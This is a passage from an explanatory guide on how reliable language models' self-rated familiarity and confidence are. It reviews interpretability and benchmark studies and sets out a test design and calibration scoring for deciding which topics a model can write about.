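Familiarity can therefore control refusals in this model, but Brzezinka also found a separate refusal pattern in a later layer, nearly unrelated to the familiarity pattern. Weakening it cut the refusal rate for the obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.36 without altering the familiarity signal in the earlier layer. The model seems to represent how familiar a name is first and determine whether to answer later, and training can change the second step without changing the first. That would explain how three model families could have the familiarity signal without it affecting their refusals.

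The steering results come from one model and one type of entity, and Brzezinka tested the patterns on the same athletes he used to find them. He also steered every token of the answer, so the results show that familiarity can drive refusals, but not that it normally does. He did not ask the model for a rating. If ratings work like refusals, a model could represent a guild as unfamiliar and still give it a 7.

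### Reading frequency from a model's activations

Activations can also contain rough information about how often a term appeared in training. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, started from a regularity in how models recall facts. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", many layers turn the activations for the musician into those for the instrument. For some types of fact, one simple formula can replace all these steps:

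activations for the answer ≈ W × activations for the subject + b.

Researchers estimate W, a fixed table of numbers, and b, a fixed list of numbers, from eight examples. If the formula works for musicians and their instruments, the same W and b also produce "guitar" for Cat Stevens.

The formula worked reliably for types of fact whose subjects and answers appeared together in the training text at least about 1,000 times on average for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and about 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter one. The timing of these appearances during training didn't matter.

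Merullo and colleagues then trained a statistical model to do the reverse, using how well the formula worked to predict how often an answer such as "trumpet" occurred in the training text. After learning from OLMo, it predicted counts for GPT-J, an open model with different training data, to within a factor of ten 65% of the time. The figure was 42% for predictions from token probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. When the statistical model learned from GPT-J and predicted counts for OLMo, its figure fell to 49%, compared with 41% for both alternatives.

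A factor of ten either way is a loose standard, since an estimate of 1,000 would count as right for any true count from 100 to 10,000. Some estimates were off by much more. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Estimates of how often two terms appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

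So weights can retain more about the frequency of a common term than Nik Khah's faint traces of single sentences suggest. But Merullo and colleagues needed access to the activations and a second model with known counts to extract this information. A model that rates glovers' guilds has neither, and their study doesn't test whether any of the information reaches its ratings. The popularity scores that Mozafari and colleagues collected roughly tracked exposure counts, though a model could also have learned who is famous from text that describes them as famous.

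### How confidence forms after an answer

When a model states its confidence, unlike when it rates familiarity, it has already produced an answer that it can evaluate. It might evaluate the answer only when the prompt asks for a rating, or it might form a confidence estimate while producing the answer and report it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments to test which of these happens.

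The experiments mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, another open Google model, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question and the model's own answer, then a line break, then instructions for rating confidence, and finally a colon, after which the model gave its rating. Activations can't depend on later tokens, so any estimate of confidence at the line break must have formed without influence from the request for a rating.

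The researchers first steered the model by adding or subtracting a pattern that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, testing this at different tokens. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.

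Another experiment used patching, which means damaging one part of the computation and then restoring the original activations at a single point. When the researchers replaced the representation of the answer with an average over other questions, the model's stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in later layers.

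The researchers tested whether the line break holds the confidence itself or only a copy of the answer, from which later layers compute the confidence. They swapped the activations there between questions, leaving the question and answer in the prompt unchanged. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating for a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating for the low-confidence one. Swaps between two high-confidence questions caused no such shift, so the earlier swaps mainly transferred the confidence itself.

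Finally, they blocked routes that could carry information to the final colon. Cutting it off from the question and the answer had no more effect than cutting it off from an irrelevant token, which changed about 10% of ratings. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%, but only with a shortened prompt. The original prompt had more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, and these could have passed the information along.

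Together, these results suggest that the model forms an estimate as it answers, stores it just after the answer and reads it out later. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other models, including one that reasons at length before answering. They call this the dominant route but do not rule out others.

The ratings were moderately good. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12, meaning that stated confidence differed from the share of right answers by an average of 12 percentage points. Their AUC (also written AUROC) for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

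The ratings also reflected more than the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even so, the stated confidence was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers than the average token probability, which had an AUC of 0.75.

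### Tracing confidence to training documents

A model could also learn to state confidence by copying how people and assistants talk about it. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for signs of this with a method called TracVC. They asked open models a question, then asked for the probability that the answer was right. They then searched the training data for ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the reply.

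TracVC then estimates how much each document influenced the rating. Training on a text shifts a model's weights in a particular direction. TracVC calculates this direction for the document and for the exchange containing the rating, using only the weights that represent input tokens. The more similar the two directions, the higher the document's influence score.

For each question, Xia and colleagues compared each of ten documents about the subject with each of ten about confidence, making 100 pairs. They divided the number of pairs in which the subject document had more influence by the number in which the confidence document did. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, which means the subject document had more influence in about 59% of pairs for the smaller model and 44% for the larger. They conclude that the larger model may imitate expressions of certainty without learning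 when they are justified.

This is weak evidence for imitation. The two percentages are not very far from 50%, and two models are too few to show an effect of model size. For OLMo2-13B, averaging the influence scores instead of counting pairs favoured documents about the subject, the opposite of what the ratio suggests. The search relied on shared words, so it could miss relevant documents that used different words, and it covered only twenty documents at a time for each training stage.

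Xia and colleagues note that influence scores sometimes poorly predict the effect of removing a document and retraining the model, and they did no retraining themselves. They also repeated the analysis without the stated probability, and the ratios barely changed, at 0.75 and 1.41. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio hardly depends on the rating it should explain, so it can't show why a model answered 0.9 instead of 0.5.

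### Circuits that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Wired for Overconfidence* that a model's ratings can fail to reflect an evaluation of its answer. They asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confident in a wrong answer, the researchers replaced that answer in the conversation with the correct one and asked for the rating again. In some cases the model was much less confident in the correct answer than it had been in its own wrong one.

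Zhao and colleagues used these cases to find the parts of each model that pushed the rating up. They compared each model's activations with the wrong and the right answer in place, and estimated how much each connection between parts contributed to the difference. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections could reproduce most of the inflated confidence, and removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of it. The important parts were in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Further checks suggested that these parts responded to whatever answer the model had given, mostly regardless of whether it was right.

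On questions about entities of varying popularity, weakening ten of these parts lowered the ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 for the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 for the Llama model. A lower ECE shows better calibration but not better discrimination, since lowering every rating of an overconfident model can also reduce the ECE.

Moderate steering gave the best results. With the Qwen model, stronger steering raised the ECE again, to 0.17. Zhao and colleagues say this may be because strong steering also disrupts useful information about confidence. They describe the circuit as one part of a larger system for estimating confidence, and they designed their method to find the part that inflates it.

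### What models state about their knowledge cutoff

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Models often give a cutoff date when asked, and researchers can compare this claim about training with the model's knowledge.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models and several smaller ones on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed well above guessing. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) similarly asked models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in the quality of the answers. The table shows the last such drop.

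| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | End of knowledge, economic facts | End of knowledge, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | Early 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Not tested |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | Not tested | December 2024 |
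| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | Not tested | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | None | September 2023 | Not tested | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | None | July 2024 | Not tested | July 2024 |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o gave exactly the training cutoff their developers state, even though their accuracy on economic facts had already fallen for facts from before that date. Training or instructions that mention the official date could easily produce these answers. The two DeepSeek models had the same measured cutoff but gave dates ten months apart.

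gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, gave September 2021 as its training cutoff, two years before its measured cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that cautious training or poor self-assessment could explain the gap. But September 2021 is also the official cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, gave the same date. Both models may have learned the date from text in which ChatGPT describes itself.

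A single cutoff date may not describe a model's knowledge well. Llama 3.3's knowledge ended about two years earlier for economic facts than for news. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that small OLMo2 models gave up-to-date answers to some recurring questions and years-old answers to others.

Claims to know single facts can also change while the model's knowledge stays the same. Qian and colleagues offered GPT-5 each possible value of an outcome twice, once with a claim to know it already and once as a prediction. GPT-5 chose the claim to know for 39% of the outcomes. This fell to 1% when the prompt told it to answer as if on a date before the outcome, but its accuracy was almost the same in the two conditions, at 76% and 75%.

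### How self-evaluation and imitation can both be right

The evidence for self-evaluation and the evidence for imitation are compatible if a model forms an estimate and then expresses it in a way it learned from text. The estimate would affect which answers get higher ratings, and the learned habits would affect how high the ratings are overall. Kumaran and colleagues found the estimate just after the answer, while Zhao and colleagues found the inflation of ratings where the model produces the number. Both studies included a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in their further checks, so the two processes may well occur in the same model, but neither study tested how they work together.

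GPT-5's claims about economic facts also look like a mixture. The claims were informative: in a version of the test that asked it to recall each value, it correctly recalled 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it claimed not to know. Part of this gap arose because it both knew more and claimed to know more about some periods than others, and within the same period the gap was 18 percentage points. GPT-5 also claimed far too little knowledge of some kinds of facts. It claimed to know 5% of share prices but picked the right one of four options 59% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Some of those correct choices may have come from partial knowledge, which could reasonably not count as knowing the price.

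The internal estimate could be based on something learned from text, such as which kinds of questions are usually hard. The swapping experiment shows that the activations carry confidence, but it doesn't show whether that confidence reflects this model's own knowledge. Testing that requires comparing the model with others.

How much a rating reflects self-evaluation rather than remembered text probably depends on the kind of rating. The evidence for self-evaluation is strongest for stated confidence, because the model has an answer to evaluate. A stated cutoff date may be little more than a remembered sentence. A familiarity rating for glovers' guilds probably falls in between, since the model has not yet produced an answer and can draw only on the name, whatever it associates with the name, and how people usually talk about obscure subjects. None of these experiments traced a rating from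 1 to 10 through a model, so how much each source contributes to such a rating is unknown.

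## Collecting the ratings and building the held-out test

The practical way to find out how informative a 7 for glovers' guilds is is to compare the model's ratings with its answers. The person with the thousand topics can collect ratings for some of them, ask the model questions about the same topics, and see whether higher ratings go with more correct answers. A vague request can spoil ratings that would otherwise be useful, and useless ratings can look good if the test is careless.

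### Wording the request

The prompt should specify what the model is estimating. Instead of "How well do you know this topic?", it could be "If you had to answer 20 factual questions about this topic without looking anything up, how many would you get right?" The model's estimate can then be compared with its score on a test.

Definitions can also lead a model to rate the wrong thing. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked models to rate their knowledge of bacterial species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if a name was not a real species. The longest of their three prompts defined "limited" by criteria such as fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. A model that follows this definition estimates how much biologists have published about a species, which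 may differ from how much of that information the model can produce.

The ratings still had some value. Münch and colleagues compared the ratings they got with this request to the models' accuracy on traits such as cell shape and spore formation. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common one. Balanced accuracy was 72.6% for species rated limited, 76.2% for moderate and 79.7% for extensive. Accuracy rose with the rating, but the seven-point gap between limited and extensive is too small to treat "extensive" as a guarantee.

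The benefit also depended on the trait. When the researchers picked the best model for each trait and kept only the species for which it rated its knowledge as extensive, balanced accuracy for Gram staining, a standard way of classifying bacteria, rose from 69.5% to 98.1%. It barely changed for motility and fell by 7 points for tolerance of extreme environments. The Gram staining result may overstate the benefit, because models did worst on species whose staining varies and the filter may have removed many of these.

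One model's labels can't replace another's. Of 3,884 real species, only 91 got the same label from all 22 models tested. GPT-4 labeled 111 species "extensive", while GPT-4o mini labeled 1,391. The correlation between the labels and the number of Google results for each species was 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.36 for GPT-4o mini.

### Numbers, labels and rankings

Models' numeric confidence ratings tend to bunch together. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored texts on thirteen qualities and gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each score. About 30% of the confidence values were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. Confidence was also almost unrelated to how far a score fell from the seven models' consensus (average rank correlation −0.08).

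Counting how many topics get each value shows whether the ratings are bunched. If 800 of the thousand topics are rated 7 or 8, a cut-off at 7 can't filter out many. Some small models give nearly everything the top rating.

Labels let the person define each level, but just switching from numbers to words probably won't improve the ratings. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found that models' self-ratings stayed much the same when a verbal scale replaced the numerical one.

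A full ranking prevents bunching because the model has to put every topic in a different place. But a thousand topics are too many to order reliably in one reply, and a ranking shows only relative order, so some topic comes first even if the model knows nothing about any of them. Researchers can check a ranking by shuffling the list and asking again. If topics rank higher when they appear near the top of the request, the ranking partly reflects their position there.

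Anchors, which are topics that already have scores, can supply the missing level. The model only has to place each new topic relative to a few of them. *Have (A)I Seen this Before?* (Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues, 2026) compared this format with full rankings and with direct scores, such as 1 to 5, on 15 topics. Anchored rankings agreed best with expert ratings, with correlations from 0.74 to 1.0 across different models and ways of presenting the topics, followed by full rankings and then direct scores. Search counts from Bing, Google and Wikipedia agreed less well with the experts.

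These results favour anchors, but they cover only 15 topics, and the expert ratings are people's estimates of what a model knows, not measurements of its performance. An expert and a model could agree perfectly just by ranking the topics by fame. The anchors also came with expert scores, which the other two formats lacked, and this extra information may explain part of their advantage. Someone who uses anchors should therefore choose topics on which they have already measured the model's accuracy.

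### Choices with consequences

A model can also show its confidence by what it does. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this with a game. The model first sees a record of 50 questions, including whether a simulated teammate answered each one correctly. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. Ackerman had already put the same questions to the model without a teammate, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

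He tested 17 models on science and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A model could do fairly well just by delegating questions that look hard, so he removed the effect of features such as length, topic and human difficulty ratings. The remaining correlation between getting a question right alone and choosing to answer it was never above 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also compared delegation with how uncertain the original answer had been. The highest correlation there was nearly 0.5.

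These relationships are modest. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models may have improved further.

Delegation is biased in its own ways. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered everything correctly. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, and that the pattern was similar when models could pass instead of delegating. How often a model delegates is therefore partly habit, so which questions it delegates is more informative. Several models also delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better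 than average on them.

For the thousand topics, the equivalent would be to have the model choose between writing the article itself and handing it to a researcher with a known accuracy. Each choice is binary, so it carries less information than a rating from 0 to 20 and works better as a second check on topics near the cut-off. If the model makes the same choice for nearly every topic, whatever the researcher's accuracy, its choices are weak evidence of what it knows.

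### Before or after an answer

A rating given after an answer can draw on the confidence estimate that Kumaran and colleagues found, but a rating given before any answer takes much less work to collect, because it doesn't require questions for every topic. It is also the only kind that helps someone decide which articles to let the model write. The person with the thousand topics therefore needs ratings given before an answer, and should test those rather than assume that results for confidence after an answer apply to them.

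Asking models to rate something other than confidence may work better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had twelve models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, ability, effort and four other qualities from 1 to 10. The best scale for each model separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUC depending on the models and task difficulty. This overstates the advantage, because the researchers picked each model's best scale after seeing the results. Effort predicted failure best on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence did best on recall tasks. The researchers report that ability and effort ratings were also informative when models gave them before attempting a task.

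Questions about glovers' guilds mostly require recall, so it makes sense to ask the model to rate its ability or predict its score. Anyone who collects several ratings at once should vary their order, because an early rating can influence later ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues varied the order but always asked for confidence last.

A model that reasons before replying may try out some questions before it gives a rating. This is acceptable, but it makes the rating depend on the reasoning effort, so the effort should be the same for the test and the full list.

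### Fresh sessions, no search and several wordings

Each rating should come from a new session that contains only the request and one topic. In a long conversation, earlier topics become anchors for later ratings, so a 9 for the Krebs cycle may pull the next rating down. Even irrelevant context can change a model's output. In Ackerman's game, nearly 30% of a model's answers differed from those it had given to the same questions outside the game. Repeating a few topics at the start and end of the list can show whether their ratings shift.

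Search has to be off for both the ratings and the test, because the model will write the articles unaided. With search on, a rating may reflect a page the model has just found. Links in the replies suggest that search is on, as do correct answers about events after the model's release. Chat apps may also add stored information about the user, so it is safer to connect to the model directly, without tools.

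Comparing ratings collected with different wordings shows how much they depend on the request. Münch and colleagues tried their three requests on invented species names. With the shortest request, which didn't offer "NA", the small model Llama 3 8B claimed some knowledge of 98% of the names. Adding that option lowered the figure only to 97.5%. With the longest request, which also defined each level in detail, it fell to 74%. For larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figure was at most 1.5% with any of the three requests.

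Asking for each rating in three different wordings is enough to show whether the ratings depend heavily on the wording. If all three put the topics in roughly the same order, their average is a reasonable rating. If the order changes a lot, the differences between topics come mostly from the wording, and repeating one request a hundred times won't fix that.

### Writing the questions

One question about glovers' guilds tests only one fact, so each topic needs several. *LADDER* (2026), a study of how models assess themselves by subject, used 25 questions for each of 20 school and university subjects. Questions about a topic should cover what an article on it would need, such as who could join a guild and how it punished bad work. It helps to list these points from reference works before writing any questions, because otherwise the writer tends to pick facts that are easy to find or amusingly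 obscure.

Short-answer questions are better than multiple choice here because an article doesn't give the model a list of options, and options make questions much easier. In Ackerman's baseline tests, models averaged 48% correct with four options and 23% without them. Guessing accounts for some of the difference, and seeing the right answer probably helps too. If most topics score near 0% or 100%, the questions need to be made easier or harder to show differences between topics.

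Facts newer than the training data serve as a control. The model can't have stored them, so it should get almost none right in short-answer form. With multiple choice, it could do much better by picking plausible options, as Ye and colleagues' probe probably did. The facts should date from after the model's release, because the stated cutoff can be wrong. They should also be scored separately, because a model that can't report last month's archaeological find may still know enough to write about medieval guilds.

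Altered questions test whether a model can do more than repeat a familiar answer. A common question in biology textbooks is how many molecules of NADH one turn of the Krebs cycle produces, and the answer is three. The writer can change it to how many the cycle produces from five molecules of acetyl-CoA, where the answer is fifteen. In a history question, the writer can replace London with York, as long as a reliable source gives a different answer for York.

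Memorised answers can also affect models' ratings of their own abilities. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked models whether they could solve problems in science, medicine and related fields, then altered the problems and asked again. They report more than 45% inconsistency in these judgments, with the largest effect in science and medicine, and conclude that the models' confidence comes from memorised solutions. Some inconsistency would be reasonable if the changes made the problems harder, so someone who knows the subject should check that each altered question is about as difficult as the original and has one clear answer. If a model's score on a topic falls sharply only on the altered questions, it has probably memorised the standard ones.

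### Splitting and grading

If researchers choose wordings, adjust difficulty or work out how to convert ratings into expected accuracy using the same topics as the final test, the ratings will look better than they are. They therefore need separate topics for development and for the final test.

All the questions on a topic have to go in the same group, either development or final test. If ten questions about glovers' guilds are in the development group and ten are in the final test, the person already knows roughly how well the model does on glovers' guilds. A correction that memorised each topic's score would then do very well on the final test but be useless for the other 960 topics. Closely related topics, such as glovers' and tanners' guilds, should also go in the same group. A large drop in performance between development and the final test is a sign that the choices fitted the development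 topics too closely.

The grader should see the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, but not the rating. A grader who knows that the model rated a topic 9 may be more lenient with a vague answer. Mixing replies from different topics also helps keep one good answer from influencing the grade of the next.

Another model can do most of the grading, but its grades need checking. Ackerman used three models as graders, none from the developer of the model he was testing, and dropped the answers on which they disagreed. Those answers may well be the vague ones, so a person should grade them instead of dropping them. Ackerman also excluded questions that models declined to answer. A refusal still leaves an article without the fact, so the test should count refusals as not correct and record them separately from wrong answers. A second person should grade a sample, and frequent disagreement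 means the reference answers are too loose.

### Invented items

Only invented items, or foils, can show whether a model claims familiarity with things it can't know. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) has the largest collection, with 62,411 invented concepts, and tested 23 models on all or some of them. About 37,000 are technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", made by swapping parts of real ones. The rest are names of events, works and places, such as "Battle for Wagner", made by combining a common pattern with an unrelated name.

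To check that a concept didn't exist, Jung and Gonen searched for it with four different capitalizations in Dolma, a public corpus of 3.4 billion documents. They rejected any concept with even one match, which removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. They then removed some of the names that reused the same pattern too often.

A concept can exist without being in Dolma, so they ran two more checks on 2,260 of the remaining concepts. A model with web search flagged 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a variant form that appeared in Dolma, although some of these variants meant something else. Removing either group hardly changed the results.

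They then asked whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Another model judged whether each reply treated the concept as real. Six models answered questions about the full set, and the table shows how often they treated a concept as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
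| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

The six models treated invented concepts as real in 33.4% of cases when asked what the concept meant, which presupposes that it exists, and in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Gemma 3 raises both averages a lot. Without it, they would be about 23% and 10%, a similar ratio. Newer and larger models also show the gap. On a smaller set of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 42% as real when asked what they meant and 6% when asked whether they existed.

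The question "How well do you know the bylaws of this guild?" also assumes that the guild exists. A rating request should therefore allow the reply "I don't recognise this", although the results for Llama 3 8B show that this option may not be enough.

Neither larger size nor specialised training reliably reduced false answers. Within the Qwen 3 family, false answers became rarer up to 14 billion parameters, then more common at 32 billion. Among models with extra training in medicine or law, one did much better than its general counterpart on invented terms from its own field, and two did worse. Search often helped, as Jung and Gonen noticed with chat products that look things up before answering. This is another reason to turn search off when testing what a model can do unaided.

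Münch and colleagues found an even wider range with 200 invented species names. The names came in four groups of 50: pairs of English words, pairs of Latin-sounding words, a real genus with an invented species name, and an invented genus with a real species name. Across 57 models, the share of names a model claimed to know ranged from 0.5% to 92%, though many of these claims were of only limited knowledge. Their project page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, gives about 65% for the weakest models when only stronger claims are counted.

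### Why foils need real items beside them

Foils measure false claims of familiarity but not false denials. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score on foils, even though it would also deny knowing about the Krebs cycle. The same requests therefore have to include real topics that the model demonstrably knows.

This is a practical problem, because cautious models do well on foils. In the bacteria study, GPT-5 Nano rejected the most invented names (99.5%), but it also replied "NA" for about twice as many real species as other models did. Jung and Gonen also tested well-documented concepts, each with at least 500 matches in Dolma. The models that most often declined to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones.

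Jung and Gonen argue that foils can also stand in for rare real concepts, which are harder to collect. They compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts and at 0.31 with those for common ones. But a generally cautious model declines often on both invented and rare concepts, which would raise the correlation even if the model could tell them apart. Results on foils may therefore indicate how a model treats obscure topics, but a test should still include real rare concepts.

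A refusal can also contain mistakes. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which a model had declined to treat an invented concept as real, and found that 11 included false or made-up information about something else.

Famous fictional items are not foils, because a model has probably trained on a lot of text about them. A high familiarity rating is correct for Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's underwater home, but false for an invented city such as Norminsk. Both examples come from *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), which compared how statements about the two kinds of item affected 21 models.

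The researchers showed each model a list of 100 statements as context and then asked whether ordinary facts were true, such as that Surat is in India. The number of facts that models stopped accepting was generally higher after a list about invented items than after one about well-known fiction. The researchers couldn't search the training data, so they used the statements' sources to infer how familiar they were to the models. The two kinds of item affect models differently, so a test that used a well-known fictional place such as Bikini Bottom as a foil would penalise a model for correctly recognising it.

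### A design for 40 topics

One or two people can manage a test on 40 of the thousand topics. The model first gives each topic one quick rating from 1 to 10. The testers then sort the topics into five bands (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10) and draw eight at random from each, because a simple random sample might contain too few low-rated topics to compare with the high-rated ones. If a band has fewer than eight topics, the testers take them all and draw the rest from the next band.

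Two topics from each band go into the development group and six into the final test. Every topic gets 20 scored questions, four of them altered, plus two questions about facts newer than the model's release. Every topic also gets a foil, which is an invented topic of the same kind, such as the bylaws of a guild that never existed. The person should search the web to check that the foil isn't real. Ten famous fictional items, such as the rules of Quidditch, go into the same pool but get a separate score.

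| | Development | Final test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real topics | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Scored questions, 20 per topic | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Questions on newer facts, 2 per topic | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Foils | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Famous fictional items | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Direct ratings, 9 per item | 198 | 612 | 810 |
| Anchored ratings, 4 per topic or foil | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Answers, 3 per question | 660 | 1,980 | 2,640 |

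The nine direct ratings come from three wordings of the request, each used in three fresh sessions. This shows how much the ratings vary by chance and how much they depend on the wording. Collecting three answers per question likewise shows how much the answers vary by chance. More repeats would add little, because a model that lacks a fact will usually still lack it on the tenth attempt. Adding topics is a better use of spare time, since even 30 leave a wide margin of error.

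The person tests the development topics first, to check whether the questions are too easy, whether the ratings cluster in a narrow range and whether search is really off. The person then picks five of these topics as anchors, choosing ones on which the model's measured scores are well spread out, say 4, 8, 12, 16 and 19 out of 20. The anchored request lists these topics with their scores and asks the model where a new topic belongs among them. The list runs from lowest to highest score in two of the four sessions and from highest to lowest in the other two, in case the order affects the answer.

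After that, the wordings, the questions and the grading rules should stay fixed. The person writes down what result would justify the cut-off at 7, then collects the ratings for the final 30 topics and their foils, and collects the answers in separate sessions. Grading 2,640 short answers at 20 seconds each takes about 15 hours. A model can do most of the grading if a person checks a few hundred of its decisions.

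The model should also write full articles on ten of the final topics, two from each band. A fact-checker should verify 20 randomly chosen statements in each article and note which points on the topic's list are missing. If topics with high quiz scores don't produce more accurate and complete articles, the quiz is a poor substitute for the task, and the person should compare the ratings with a larger set of articles instead.

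## Scoring the ratings against the test results

After the test, every answer has a rating from the model and a grade from the grader. Researchers use several scores to measure how well the two agree, and the same ratings can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose the person with the thousand topics also asked the model how sure it was of its answers to the 200 development questions, and the model only replied 95%, 80% or 60%.

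| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All answers (mean 86%) | 200 | 132 | 66% |

The model was 20 points too confident at every level, but it was right more often when it was more confident.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. They take the gap between the mean stated confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

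ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − mean stated confidence|.

With one bin for each reply, this gives 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.20. ECE is the score to use when you want to know whether you can take the percentages at face value, and in this example you can't.

Ratings can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that gave a rating of 66% every time would have an ECE of zero on these answers but no discrimination, like the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about any constant rating equal to the overall accuracy.

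ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence for 50 answers that are all right, and 99% for another 50, of which 45 are right. If the two groups fall in separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 9 points in each, so ECE is 9 points. If a single bin covers 90% to 100%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero.

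### Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − y)².

A right answer rated at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 200 answers add up to 49.7, so the score is 49.7 divided by 200, or 0.2485. A perfect score is 0, and rating every answer at 50% scores 0.25 no matter how many are right.

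Saying 66% every time would score 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244, which is better than the model did. Unlike the constant, the model's ratings contain some information about which answers are right, but the penalty for overconfidence outweighs that advantage. Replacing the three numbers with better ones can remove the penalty, as a later section explains. The comparison with always saying "correct" in Ye and colleagues' study has the same purpose.

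Some researchers report the comparison as a Brier skill score, which is 1 − (Brier score ÷ baseline score). The skill score here is −0.11, and a negative score means the baseline did better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) reports this score for five leading models' predictions on 300 betting-market questions, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date. Only one of the five beat a baseline that always stated how often such events happen.

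A model gets its best average Brier score by stating its actual chance of being right. Lower scores are better. If the chance is 75%, saying 75% gives an average score of 0.1875, while saying 95% gives 0.2275.

### AUROC

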